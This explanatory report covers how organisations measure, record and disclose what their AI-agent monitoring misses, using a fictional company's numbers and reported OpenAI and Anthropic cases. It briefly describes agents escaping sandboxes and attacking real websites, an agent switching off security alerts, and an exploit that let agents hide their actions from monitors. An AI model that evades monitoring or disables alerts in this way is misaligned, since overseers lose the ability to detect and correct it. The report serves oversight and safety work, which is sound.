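The estimate is more trustworthy when the two searches rely on different evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. A customer's complaint may expose a fault that looks harmless in the agent's log. But if the searches specialise too much, for example one in passwords and the other in source code, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

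Larkfield could instead take a random sample of the sessions its monitor passed and examine them more thoroughly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with such a check. Its first layer is a set of activation probes, classifiers that need little compute and check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they pass to an AI reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, traffic skips the probes and goes straight to that reviewer if it comes from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or from the reinforcement learning that trains its frontier models by rewarding successful behaviour.

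A 5% sample at Larkfield would contain about 5,000 sessions. If a thorough search found two real problems, the best estimate for all the sessions the monitor passed would be 40, but the true number could be from about 5 to 144. If the search found none, there could still be up to about 60, by the rule of three. Larkfield has about 20 real problems a month, so the sample will usually contain none of the problems the monitor missed. Seeded tests can measure detection of problems that are too rare for random sampling, which suits common ones.

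### What a quiet month proves

Larkfield's managers can use a figure for overall detection to work out how much a quiet month, meaning one without confirmed incidents, should reassure them. One serious problem is an agent reading customer records without permission. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance of this happening in any given month, and Larkfield's overall detection for it is 56%. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example ignores false alarms, so a month without the problem is always quiet.

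In 1,000 such months, the problem would occur in about 100. Larkfield would detect it in 56 and miss it in 44. The remaining 900 months would be quiet because nothing happened. Of the 944 quiet months, 44 would contain a problem, so a quiet month lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 4.7%. If overall detection were 95%, only five of 905 quiet months would contain a problem, and the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

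This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. If *p* is the chance of a problem before the month began and *d* is overall detection, the chance that a quiet month contains a problem is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The answer depends on both inputs:

| Chance of a problem beforehand | After a quiet month, no detection | After a quiet month, 56% detection | After a quiet month, 95% detection |
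|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 15.9% | 2.1% |

When nothing is being detected because no monitor is running, the absence of alerts is not evidence that nothing went wrong. This was true of Anthropic's contractor traffic during the eleven months when its classifiers did not run on it.

Several quiet months in a row are stronger evidence than one, but only if the monitoring has a fresh chance to catch the problem each month. Suppose there is a 10% probability that an agent is reading customer records every month, and that if it is, Larkfield has an independent 56% chance of detecting it each month. Three quiet months would lower that probability from 10% to about 0.9%.

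Quiet months are weaker evidence if Larkfield's monitoring may have a blind spot. Suppose its managers think it equally likely that the monitoring catches 95% of these cases or none at all. One quiet month lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to 5.5%, but a whole year of quiet months lowers it only to 5.3%. After the first month or two, the only plausible explanations left are that agents are behaving or that the monitoring can't detect this problem, and the managers would expect more quiet months either way. They would learn far more from twenty seeded tests than from another year of waiting.

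### Where the starting estimate comes from

The managers could base their 10% on past incidents, but those counts leave out any that the monitoring missed. If Larkfield had confirmed unauthorised reading of customer records in one of 18 months, or 5.6%, it would need to divide that figure by its overall detection rate of 56% to estimate the true rate, which comes to about 10%. An estimate based on one incident is also very uncertain.

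They could also use tests of the AI model itself. AI developers assess alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends, before and after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on proxies and has to ask how well the results carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

A model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI compared models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect from a model trying to look good in a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. Test results may therefore help Larkfield choose between two models, even if they can't establish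 whether the chance of a problem is 3%, 10% or 30%.

Tests can miss some kinds of failure entirely, as well as misjudge how often failures occur. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

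OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour by changing a model's tasks and environment. OpenAI reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings show that a model can do these things, but they don't measure how often it will, because the agents look for conditions that provoke misbehaviour.

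Observing models at work avoids artificial tests, but OpenAI concedes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. So Larkfield can't treat a low rate of observed misbehaviour as independent evidence that its monitoring works if that rate came from the same monitoring. A sensible manager would try several starting estimates and see whether the decision changes.

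### What AI companies have published

Outsiders can make these calculations for an AI company only if it publishes the inputs. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three shares gives the overall detection rate for each type of deployment. GovAI also asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble the real attacks they might face, because the other results are informative only if the synthetic attacks are realistic.

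OpenAI has published the most about coverage. It said it monitored around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a review about 30 minutes after the activity, according to Help Net Security.

Two outsiders, Rein of METR and Kaufman of Redwood Research, later tested part of that claim. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks inside OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to the company's code and monitoring instructions, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and wrote a 61-page internal report. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covered.

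The testers' figures are lower than OpenAI's. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives a coverage estimate of roughly 75% to 94%. Both sets of figures could be right if they cover different months or traffic, or if OpenAI counted what it sent to the monitor and the testers counted what the monitor read. A company that publishes a coverage figure should therefore say what it counted.

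OpenAI has told METR that it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July, before the changes OpenAI was then making.

By the end of October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring. It reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the coverage more broadly as all internal deployments that use tools. These statements describe what OpenAI intends to monitor, and the 10% shortfall in Codex traffic arose within activity it already intended to monitor.

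OpenAI has also published two detection times. When it replayed the July incident, its current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In a real case in September, a model reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed. The monitors detected this in 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The replay is in effect one seeded test, and a fairly easy one for the monitors because OpenAI had revised them after the incident. The September case is better evidence of detection delay, but it doesn't help estimate how many escapes OpenAI missed.

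Those times also don't apply to all of OpenAI's monitoring. Outside frontier training, alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched alerts off for internal Codex traffic, as Diario TI reports. Even if the monitor reads every Codex session, a person could learn of a problem much later.

Anthropic has published more about detection than about coverage. It says most high-risk internal use happens where its monitors operate, but gives no percentage. It examines only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, and that traffic included its own models' break-ins at other organisations during security tests. At that rate, a problem confined to one session has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. A recurring problem would have to occur in about 1,500 sessions for Anthropic to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one.

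Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for the attacks its monitors examine, as Charnock and colleagues note. People then read roughly 30 summaries a week, according to Help Net Security, or about 50 cases, according to Anthropic's August risk report. Neither number can go into the chain formula, because either could be nearly all the serious flags or a small fraction of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which AI models summarise flagged activity and people review it. It also sometimes changes the filters between its monitors and its reviewers without measuring how many real problems the new filters discard.

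## Writing down what monitoring cannot detect

Measuring what a monitor misses is useful only if the results reach the people who rely on it. Suppose a Larkfield salesman tells a customer that the company's monitoring "may not catch all issues". That is true of every monitoring system, so the customer learns nothing about Larkfield's. He could have told her that if an agent copied source code to an outside website, Larkfield would miss it about four times in five, and that the company will test this again by the end of March.

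If the customer had put the chance of copying in a given month at 10%, she could use that information to work out that a month without alerts lowers it only to about 8%. She might then keep her own code out of the agents' reach, or search the web for leaks herself.

A **limitations register** is a maintained list of the known and suspected blind spots in an organisation's monitoring. The hard part is making each entry specific enough to use and keeping it accurate as the system changes.

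### A worked entry

Larkfield's entry for copied source code has nine fields, drawn from several sources, none of which proposes exactly this set. Most of the fields come from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a November 2026 preprint that sets out a method for deciding whether an organisation may deploy an AI system. The method includes an Evidence Validity Register, which holds the evidence for each claim and the conditions under which that evidence stops counting. Other fields come from GovAI's recommendations on what AI companies should publish, and from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which describes how outsiders should audit the most advanced AI developers.

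| Field | Larkfield's entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An agent copies source code to an outside website | Srivastava |
| Activity affected | The 30,000 sessions a month in which agents can reach the internet | GovAI |
| Evidence and date | 50 seeded tests, 2–13 November 2026 | Srivastava |
| Estimated miss rate | 78% (39 of 50 tests), with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88% | GovAI for the rate, Srivastava for the uncertainty |
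| Possible harm | Outsiders obtain the payment software and any passwords in it. Larkfield can change the passwords but cannot take back the code | Srivastava |
| Compensating measure | A network filter blocks uploads to all but 40 approved sites. It stopped 30 of 30 test uploads to other sites. One approved site hosts public code, and the filter allows uploads there | Srivastava |
| Owner | The head of security engineering | Srivastava |
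| Decisions that depend on it | Whether agents may work on the payment software, and what sales staff tell customers about leaks | Srivastava |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if Larkfield changes the agents' model, the monitor or the list of approved sites | Srivastava; Brundage and colleagues |

The miss rate includes failures at every step between the agent's action and a person who can respond. The monitor passed 20 of the 50 planted sessions as harmless, and reviewers wrongly closed another 19. The owner therefore has about as much to gain from helping the reviewers as from improving the monitor.

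Larkfield has no such figure for its suspected blind spot, harm that an agent spreads over several sessions. It should write "no estimate, untested" in that entry, because a busy reader may mistake a blank for zero. For the risk that remains after an organisation applies its safeguards, Srivastava similarly requires the record to give either an upper limit or an explicit refusal to estimate.

The harm field describes what could happen if the filter did nothing. Srivastava classes a harm as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, however good the safeguards are. That seems sensible for Larkfield, since an engineer could add a forty-first approved site at any time and the leaked code would be just as hard to recover.

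Compensating measures also need evidence. Srivastava distinguishes four levels: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, someone has measured it against a threshold fixed in advance, and an independent party has verified the measurement. Larkfield's own staff ran the 30 test uploads, so the filter can reach the third level at most. By the rule of three, it could let through up to 10% of uploads to unapproved sites.

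The decisions field is easy to leave out, because the person who writes the entry may not know who relies on it. But without the field, the manager who wants agents to work on the payment software may never learn that the entry exists. Larkfield can also use the field to see which decisions to reopen if a retest puts the miss rate at 20%.

### Recording the search for unknown blind spots

Larkfield cannot list its unknown blind spots, but it can record where it has looked for them, where it hasn't, and why.

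| Search | Made? | Result, or reason for not searching |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests of six kinds of problem | Yes, November 2026 | One new blind spot: copied source code |
| Second monitor over three months of logs | Yes, October 2026 | About 10 problems that neither monitor found |
| Harm spread over several sessions | No | Larkfield has no tool that links sessions |
| Work done through employees' personal AI accounts | No | Larkfield has no right to read those accounts |
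| Faults that customers find in agent-written code | No | Nobody had thought of asking; due in January 2027 |

The reasons matter because they call for different responses. Larkfield's board could pay for a tool that links sessions, but it could not buy access to employees' private accounts. To address those, the company would have to offer an approved service that employees prefer to their own.

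An outside checklist can suggest searches that nobody at Larkfield considered. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and societal impact. Nearly all of Larkfield's searches concern security. Under human factors, someone might ask whether engineers still read the agents' work before they approve it. The checklist's compilers could also have overlooked something.

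A search for new problems can also test the monitoring. When OpenAI's auditing agents provoke a model into misbehaving, the company can check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misbehavior. Larkfield could do this on a small scale by letting an agent look for ways to leak a worthless file and recording which attempts the monitor missed.

The rows marked "No" are open questions. In Srivastava's scheme, a claim without adequate evidence is "unresolved", and a lack of alerts from activity that nobody monitors doesn't change that. Anthropic's warning after its eleven-month gap gave readers good reason to be wary, and a list of searches would have helped them judge how wary to be.

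### Validity conditions and expiry

An accurate entry can become wrong even if no one edits it. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They propose that every audit finding state its **validity conditions**, the circumstances that must continue to hold for it to remain valid, and that it lapse automatically when a key condition fails.

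The Evidence Validity Register is a detailed proposal for doing this. Each record lists the exact configuration that produced the evidence, including the model, its instructions, tools and permissions, and the settings of the monitoring. Srivastava calls these details configuration pins. The record also states how heavily the evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence follows from the size of the change and the strength of the dependency:

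| Dependency on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone repeats the test, although an existing approval based on it can remain valid until a stated deadline. Larkfield's 78% depends on the agents' model, so a major new model would invalidate it. A minor change to the layout of the reviewers' screen might not affect it.

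Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. The firm wants to show that a separate check on its server blocks refunds above a set amount, and decides in advance that the upper confidence limit on the failure rate must not exceed 10%. In 25 forced attempts, no excessive refund goes through, but the upper confidence limit is 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. The firm adds an independent check and tries 60 times, again without a failure. The upper confidence limit falls to 6%, and the claim counts as supported. (The rule of three would give 5%, but the example uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.) A major update to the model then invalidates the evidence, and the claim is unresolved again.

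Expiry needs more care in a limitations register than in an audit report. A favourable audit finding is meant to lapse so that readers stop relying on it. If Larkfield's entry disappeared on 31 March, readers would lose a warning about a gap that might be as wide as before. An expired entry should therefore stay in the register with its miss rate marked "unknown" until someone retests. Larkfield should close the entry only when there is evidence that the gap has gone.

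Larkfield needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggering events. Srivastava's rules do not account for how small changes add up, so twenty edits to the agents' instructions could each count as a patch but together change the agents' behaviour a good deal. An expiry date forces a retest even if no single edit triggers one. The trend reported in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is a reason to keep the interval between retests short.

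Nobody has yet shown that such a register works in practice. Srivastava acknowledges this and lists hypotheses for others to test, including that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost and that different reviewers would agree on a claim's status more often than they would by chance. The rules also depend on staff declaring dependencies correctly. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, so staff gain nothing by leaving them out.

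### Tracing a faulty test back to old results

The test behind an entry can be faulty. A commentary in SC Media draws this lesson from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from test environments run by outside firms. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in an environment run by the testing firm Irregular. The model had been told it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked a real website that matched the fictional name of its target. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced back to one issue in one test scenario.

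Every customer of such a firm then has to find out whether its own tests used the faulty setup. SC Media recommends that the evaluator keep a dated record of each run that includes the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the list of targets, the model and safeguard configuration, whether customers shared the environment, and a reference to the stored evidence. Without these records, an investigator may find that the logs have expired, or that the team that ran the test knows nothing about the software it ran on.

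Suppose that in February a Larkfield engineer notices that version 2.3 of the program that plants seeded tests put the word "test" in the file paths, where reviewers could see it. Her records show that 20 of the 50 November tests used version 2.3, and that reviewers escalated nine of those 20 but only two of the other 30. The miss rate is probably closer to 93% than to 78%, although 30 tests leave it uncertain. She corrects the entry the same day and uses its decisions field to find out whom to warn. If she had kept only the totals, she would have had to discard all 50 tests.

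Larkfield should ask the same of any outside firm that tests its monitoring. SC Media suggests a contract that requires the evaluator to report a serious defect in any environment where the customer's tests ran, even if the evaluator found it during another customer's test. The customer should also have the right to ask which of its past runs the defect affected.

### What existing documents require

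AI developers already write several kinds of document that could contain such entries. A system card describes a model and its tests at release, while a risk report assesses the dangers of the developer's models more broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has proposed a more specific form. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists six claims about detection that outsiders should test from inside a developer. The first three are that monitors run in every context where the developer uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The third claim matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

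| Document or proposal | What it contributes on monitoring gaps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Whatever the developer chooses to report | No common set of fields |
| Safety cases | A link from each gap to the conclusion it weakens | Gaps that bear on no part of the argument may go unmentioned |
| EU AI Act documents | Limits of the AI system's performance, and foreseeable risks | No explicit demand for the monitoring's miss rate |
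| California SB 53 reports | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Smaller harms fall outside them |
| Apollo Research's six claims | Statements about detection that outsiders can test | monika_j and Hobbhahn leave out sandboxes and blocking, so compensating measures need a separate record |
| Validity conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Assumptions whose failure cancels a finding | They attach to audit findings, so a company must extend them to its own entries |
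| Evidence Validity Register | Evidence, configuration, uncertainty, owner and expiry | Nobody has tested it in practice |

The two laws require less about monitoring than one might expect. The EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to write instructions for the organisations that use them and technical documentation for the authorities. Providers must also monitor these systems in use and apply the results to their risk management. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026) sees a gap between that legal duty and what is technically possible, because Rao and colleagues found no validated methods or agreed metrics for such monitoring. A provider could therefore comply in good faith and still have no defensible miss rate to report. Larkfield's coding agents probably don't count as high-risk.

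California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of the most capable models. The largest of them must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The law defines as catastrophic only events such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so developers might never mention in these summaries that a monitor usually misses source code theft.

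Safety cases and Apollo Research's claims come closest to a register, because both tie monitoring to a conclusion that someone wants to draw. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make to continue safely. One is that its models never tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and another is that the developer would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A developer can't support the first claim without the second, because seeing no attempts is weak evidence when monitoring is poor.

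Claims of this kind are also easier to test than a list of caveats. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators verify or falsify what the developer asserts. A single unmonitored context falsifies a claim of full coverage, and Larkfield's claim fails because 100 of its 100,000 monthly sessions still don't reach the monitor. Knowing that the claim is false would not help a customer much unless she also had the register, which would show her which sessions those are and what the agents do in them.

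### A published example

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures whether its models behave as intended, and the weaknesses of each. It runs fixed tests, observes models in training and real use, and uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour.

When OpenAI replays real tasks with simulated tools, inconsistencies in the tools' responses can reveal to the model that the situation is artificial. When a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI can't learn what the model would have done without it. OpenAI's internal observations also reflect its own researchers' work, so they may not apply elsewhere. A hospital, for example, could test the model on hospital tasks before relying on those observations.

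The account is much less precise about the monitors. OpenAI writes that they "may miss misbehavior", but doesn't estimate how often, describe the kinds they tend to miss, or give a date for the next test. It adds that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This resembles a validity condition, but OpenAI doesn't identify any particular result that has lapsed.

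OpenAI could have written at least one more specific register entry, based on a case it had disclosed. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. The entry would describe the problem as "an agent turns off the alerts that would report it" and list the systems where this is possible, the share of seeded attempts that staff noticed by other means, and the person responsible for fixing it.

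Outsiders rarely see a company's internal list of limitations, so they can rarely compare it with the published list to measure how complete the reporting is. The available studies describe the shortage of information without measuring what companies leave out. GovAI could not assess any company's after-the-fact monitoring because none had published enough about it. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld unfavourable results. A company that publishes a short list may therefore have few blind spots or may report only a few of them.

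### Versions for different readers

Larkfield's engineers need the most detail. To fix the gap, they have to see the planted sessions, the version of the monitor that missed them, and the reasons reviewers gave for closing the flags.

Hardly any of that would help the board decide whether agents may work on the payment software. The board's version could be two sentences long: "We would miss about four in five leaks of source code, and the filter does not cover our code-hosting site. We recommend keeping agents away from the payment software until a retest in March." Directors should also see which entries have expired and which have no owner, since those are management failures that directors can correct.

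A customer wants to know whether the agents handle her data and what precautions she can take. A regulator must be able to check Larkfield's account, so it needs the raw results, the test configurations and the entries Larkfield considers unimportant. Members of the public can check very little themselves, so they need to know who did the checking, what those people examined and whether the company withheld anything.

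Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audits, with the full report going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version going to everyone else. This division doesn't suit business customers well. A bank that is about to connect Larkfield's agents to its own systems needs more than the public summary, and Larkfield could show it the full entry under a confidentiality agreement.

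### Whether to publish the gaps

Larkfield's entry would be as useful to a thief as to a customer. It shows that uploads to one approved site pass the filter, and that the monitor and reviewers will usually miss them. The agents might learn this too, because AI models train on public text and many can search the web.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's monitoring and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security limits and act with all of the user's permissions. Publishing either method before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless.

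Keeping a gap secret also does harm, because people who don't know about it will trust the monitoring too much. Someone who had read only that OpenAI monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic would have had no reason to suspect the shortfall that the two testers later reported. A company that never has to disclose a gap is also under less pressure to close it.

Secrecy protects less when an attacker could easily find the gap by trial and error. If Larkfield misses 78% of all copying, an attacker who tries will probably succeed, and hiding the figure gives almost no protection. Secrecy protects more when the monitoring catches nearly everything except what passes through one narrow route, because most attackers would be detected before they found that route.

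Larkfield can often publish what readers need and withhold what an attacker needs. For example, it could disclose that it would usually miss copied source code, along with the miss rate and the possible harm, without naming the approved site. This doesn't work for gaps in coverage, because anyone who learns that sessions on a certain server go unmonitored knows where to misbehave. But a company can usually connect a server to its monitoring within weeks, so a short delay in publication solves the problem. Delay works poorly for a blind spot that nobody knows how to fix, because it would postpone publication indefinitely.

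The test of OpenAI's monitoring shows how tiers and delay work together in practice. OpenAI received the testers' full report, and METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the testers had finished. OpenAI says the fixes to its production safeguards were in place by then, so the delay probably protected it. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those 72 days, and customers deciding whether to adopt it knew nothing of the findings. Readers of the summary also could not judge what was missing, because OpenAI could redact sensitive information and, according to The Straits Times, the testers could not independently disclose the redactions.

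Tiered publication works better when an independent person sees everything and can tell the public what the omissions mean. Redwood Research proposes this for experiments on how well monitors can read a model's chain of thought. Outside experts would receive the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings with only the necessary redactions. Apollo Research obtained something closer to this from OpenAI in November. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. SB 53 provides a weaker safeguard. A developer that redacts a document covered by the law must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

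Larkfield should set the publication date of a delayed entry when it opens the entry, and give that date to someone outside the engineering department. If the gap is still open on that date, Larkfield can publish the harm and the miss rate but keep withholding the route.

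## How stated limitations change decisions

Suppose Larkfield wants to sell access to its coding agents to other companies. The release would bring in $1 million. But if the agents have an undetected tendency to read customer records without permission, Larkfield would also lose $30 million in compensation and cancelled contracts. If the chance of that problem is *q*, the release is worth $1 million − *q* × $30 million on average. Larkfield should not release the agents when *q* is above 1/30, or about 3.3%.

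The managers initially put the chance at 10%, and a month has passed without an alert. Whether Larkfield should release now depends on the overall detection rate. If the rate is 56%, the chance falls to 4.7% and the average loss of $1.4 million outweighs the gain, so Larkfield should wait. If the rate is 95%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the average loss is about $170,000, so Larkfield should release.

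How good the monitoring has to be depends on the starting estimate:

| Chance of the problem beforehand | Overall detection needed to justify release after a quiet month |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 92% |

A manager who starts from 1% can reasonably ignore a warning about the monitor, because she would release even without monitoring. The warning could reverse the decision for the others.

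The same arithmetic can estimate how much it is worth to learn the detection rate. Suppose the managers who started from 10% have no detection figure and think 56% and 95% equally likely. The chance of a problem after the quiet month is then about 2.7%, so they release, for an average gain of about $200,000. If seeded tests could settle which figure is right, they would hold at 56% and release at 95%, raising the average gain to about $410,000. The tests are therefore worth about $200,000 to Larkfield, probably far more than they cost.

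Expected loss is an average, so it can make a ruinous risk look acceptable. Srivastava therefore separates it from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and requires at least one such scenario for every high-consequence harm. If Larkfield has only $20 million in the bank, its directors might refuse even a 0.6% chance of losing $30 million.

### How people respond to a stated limitation

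The calculation assumes that managers use the figure they receive. Most of the evidence on whether people do so comes from outside AI.

Telling readers that a statistic was uncertain reduced their trust only slightly in five experiments by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. The experiments involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. Readers saw a statistic alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, and their trust in the number and its source fell mostly when the statement was verbal. Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them, but Larkfield can probably publish a miss rate with its confidence interval without losing much trust. The experiments measured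 trust, though, and a reader can trust a figure without acting on it.

Readers also misjudge verbal statements. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports that used terms such as "very likely". People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Adding the numerical range beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the intended meanings.

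Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people's judgments worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from other students who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the increase, so their own estimates rose from about $17 to about $18. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

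A company that has published its monitoring gaps might similarly feel entitled to take more risk. This is a guess, because students in a coin-jar experiment are in a very different position from an AI developer. But *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore work better for gaps the company can close.

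Financial auditing is a closer parallel, because auditors issue formal warnings to people with money at stake. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year adds a going-concern warning to the audit report. *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (Kausar, Taffler and Tan, 2009) found that shares in American companies underperformed by about 14% over the year after such a warning. Investors apparently took months to absorb a prominent statement from an independent expert. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) found that share prices initially fell more sharply when the warning also put the company in breach of a loan agreement. In those cases, a contract already specified the consequences of the warning.

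Most experiments on AI have looked at chatbots' answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answer opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

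A year later, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) reported less encouraging results in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in images, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, and some had its uncertain parts highlighted. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people grew more confident after wrongly relying on the model.

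A general disclaimer can thus make people more cautious without making them more accurate. At Larkfield, it might delay safe releases along with unsafe ones. None of these experiments tested how managers decide on a release when given a monitor's miss rate, so applying the results to such decisions is an inference.

### Why a warning may change nothing

Some statements are as generic as the Larkfield salesman's. A manager who reads one still cannot tell whether to release, and will probably do what she had already planned.

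Some limitations are disclosed only after the decisions they could have changed. On 18 August 2026, five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not applied its monitoring to every training run and every use of a model with tools. The statement could inform decisions about later runs, but it came too late for anyone who might have objected to the July evaluation.

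A stated limitation can be precise and timely without specifying what should happen as a result. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour during a training run and uses this to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. It has not published the number of flags that would require a pause. If Larkfield's head of sales and head of security both read that the monitor misses 78% of copied source code, one may see a reason to stop and the other a reason to be careful.

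Finally, the person who understands the warning may have no authority to act on it. Srivastava treats a claim of human oversight as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse an action, however attentive the reviewer is. The same reasoning applies to a limitations register. If Larkfield's security engineers maintain the register but only the head of sales can delay a release, its entries will have an effect only when he agrees with them.

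### Fixing the consequence in advance

An organisation can deal with several of these failures by deciding what a limitation will lead to before anyone knows the test results. For the release of its agents, Larkfield could write down these rules:

| Consequence | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Full release | The lower confidence limit on overall detection is at least 69% |
| Restricted use | Detection falls short, but network permissions keep the agents away from customer records |
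| Added check | The agents need some records, so a person approves each request to read one |
| Delay | Neither safeguard is ready, and the board decides again after a fix and a retest |
| Refusal | Tests show agents getting round the safeguards, and nobody knows how to stop them |

Suppose Larkfield then catches 48 of 60 seeded problems. The best estimate of 80% is well above the threshold, but the confidence interval extends below it, to about 68%, so the full release must wait. Managers who had not set the threshold beforehand could easily persuade themselves that 68% was close enough, or that the best estimate was what mattered.

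Restricted use may be better than full release or delay. If keeping the agents away from customer records reduced the income to $600,000 and the possible loss to $3 million, the average gain would be about $460,000 at a 4.7% chance of the problem. A full release would lose about $400,000 on average, and waiting would earn nothing.

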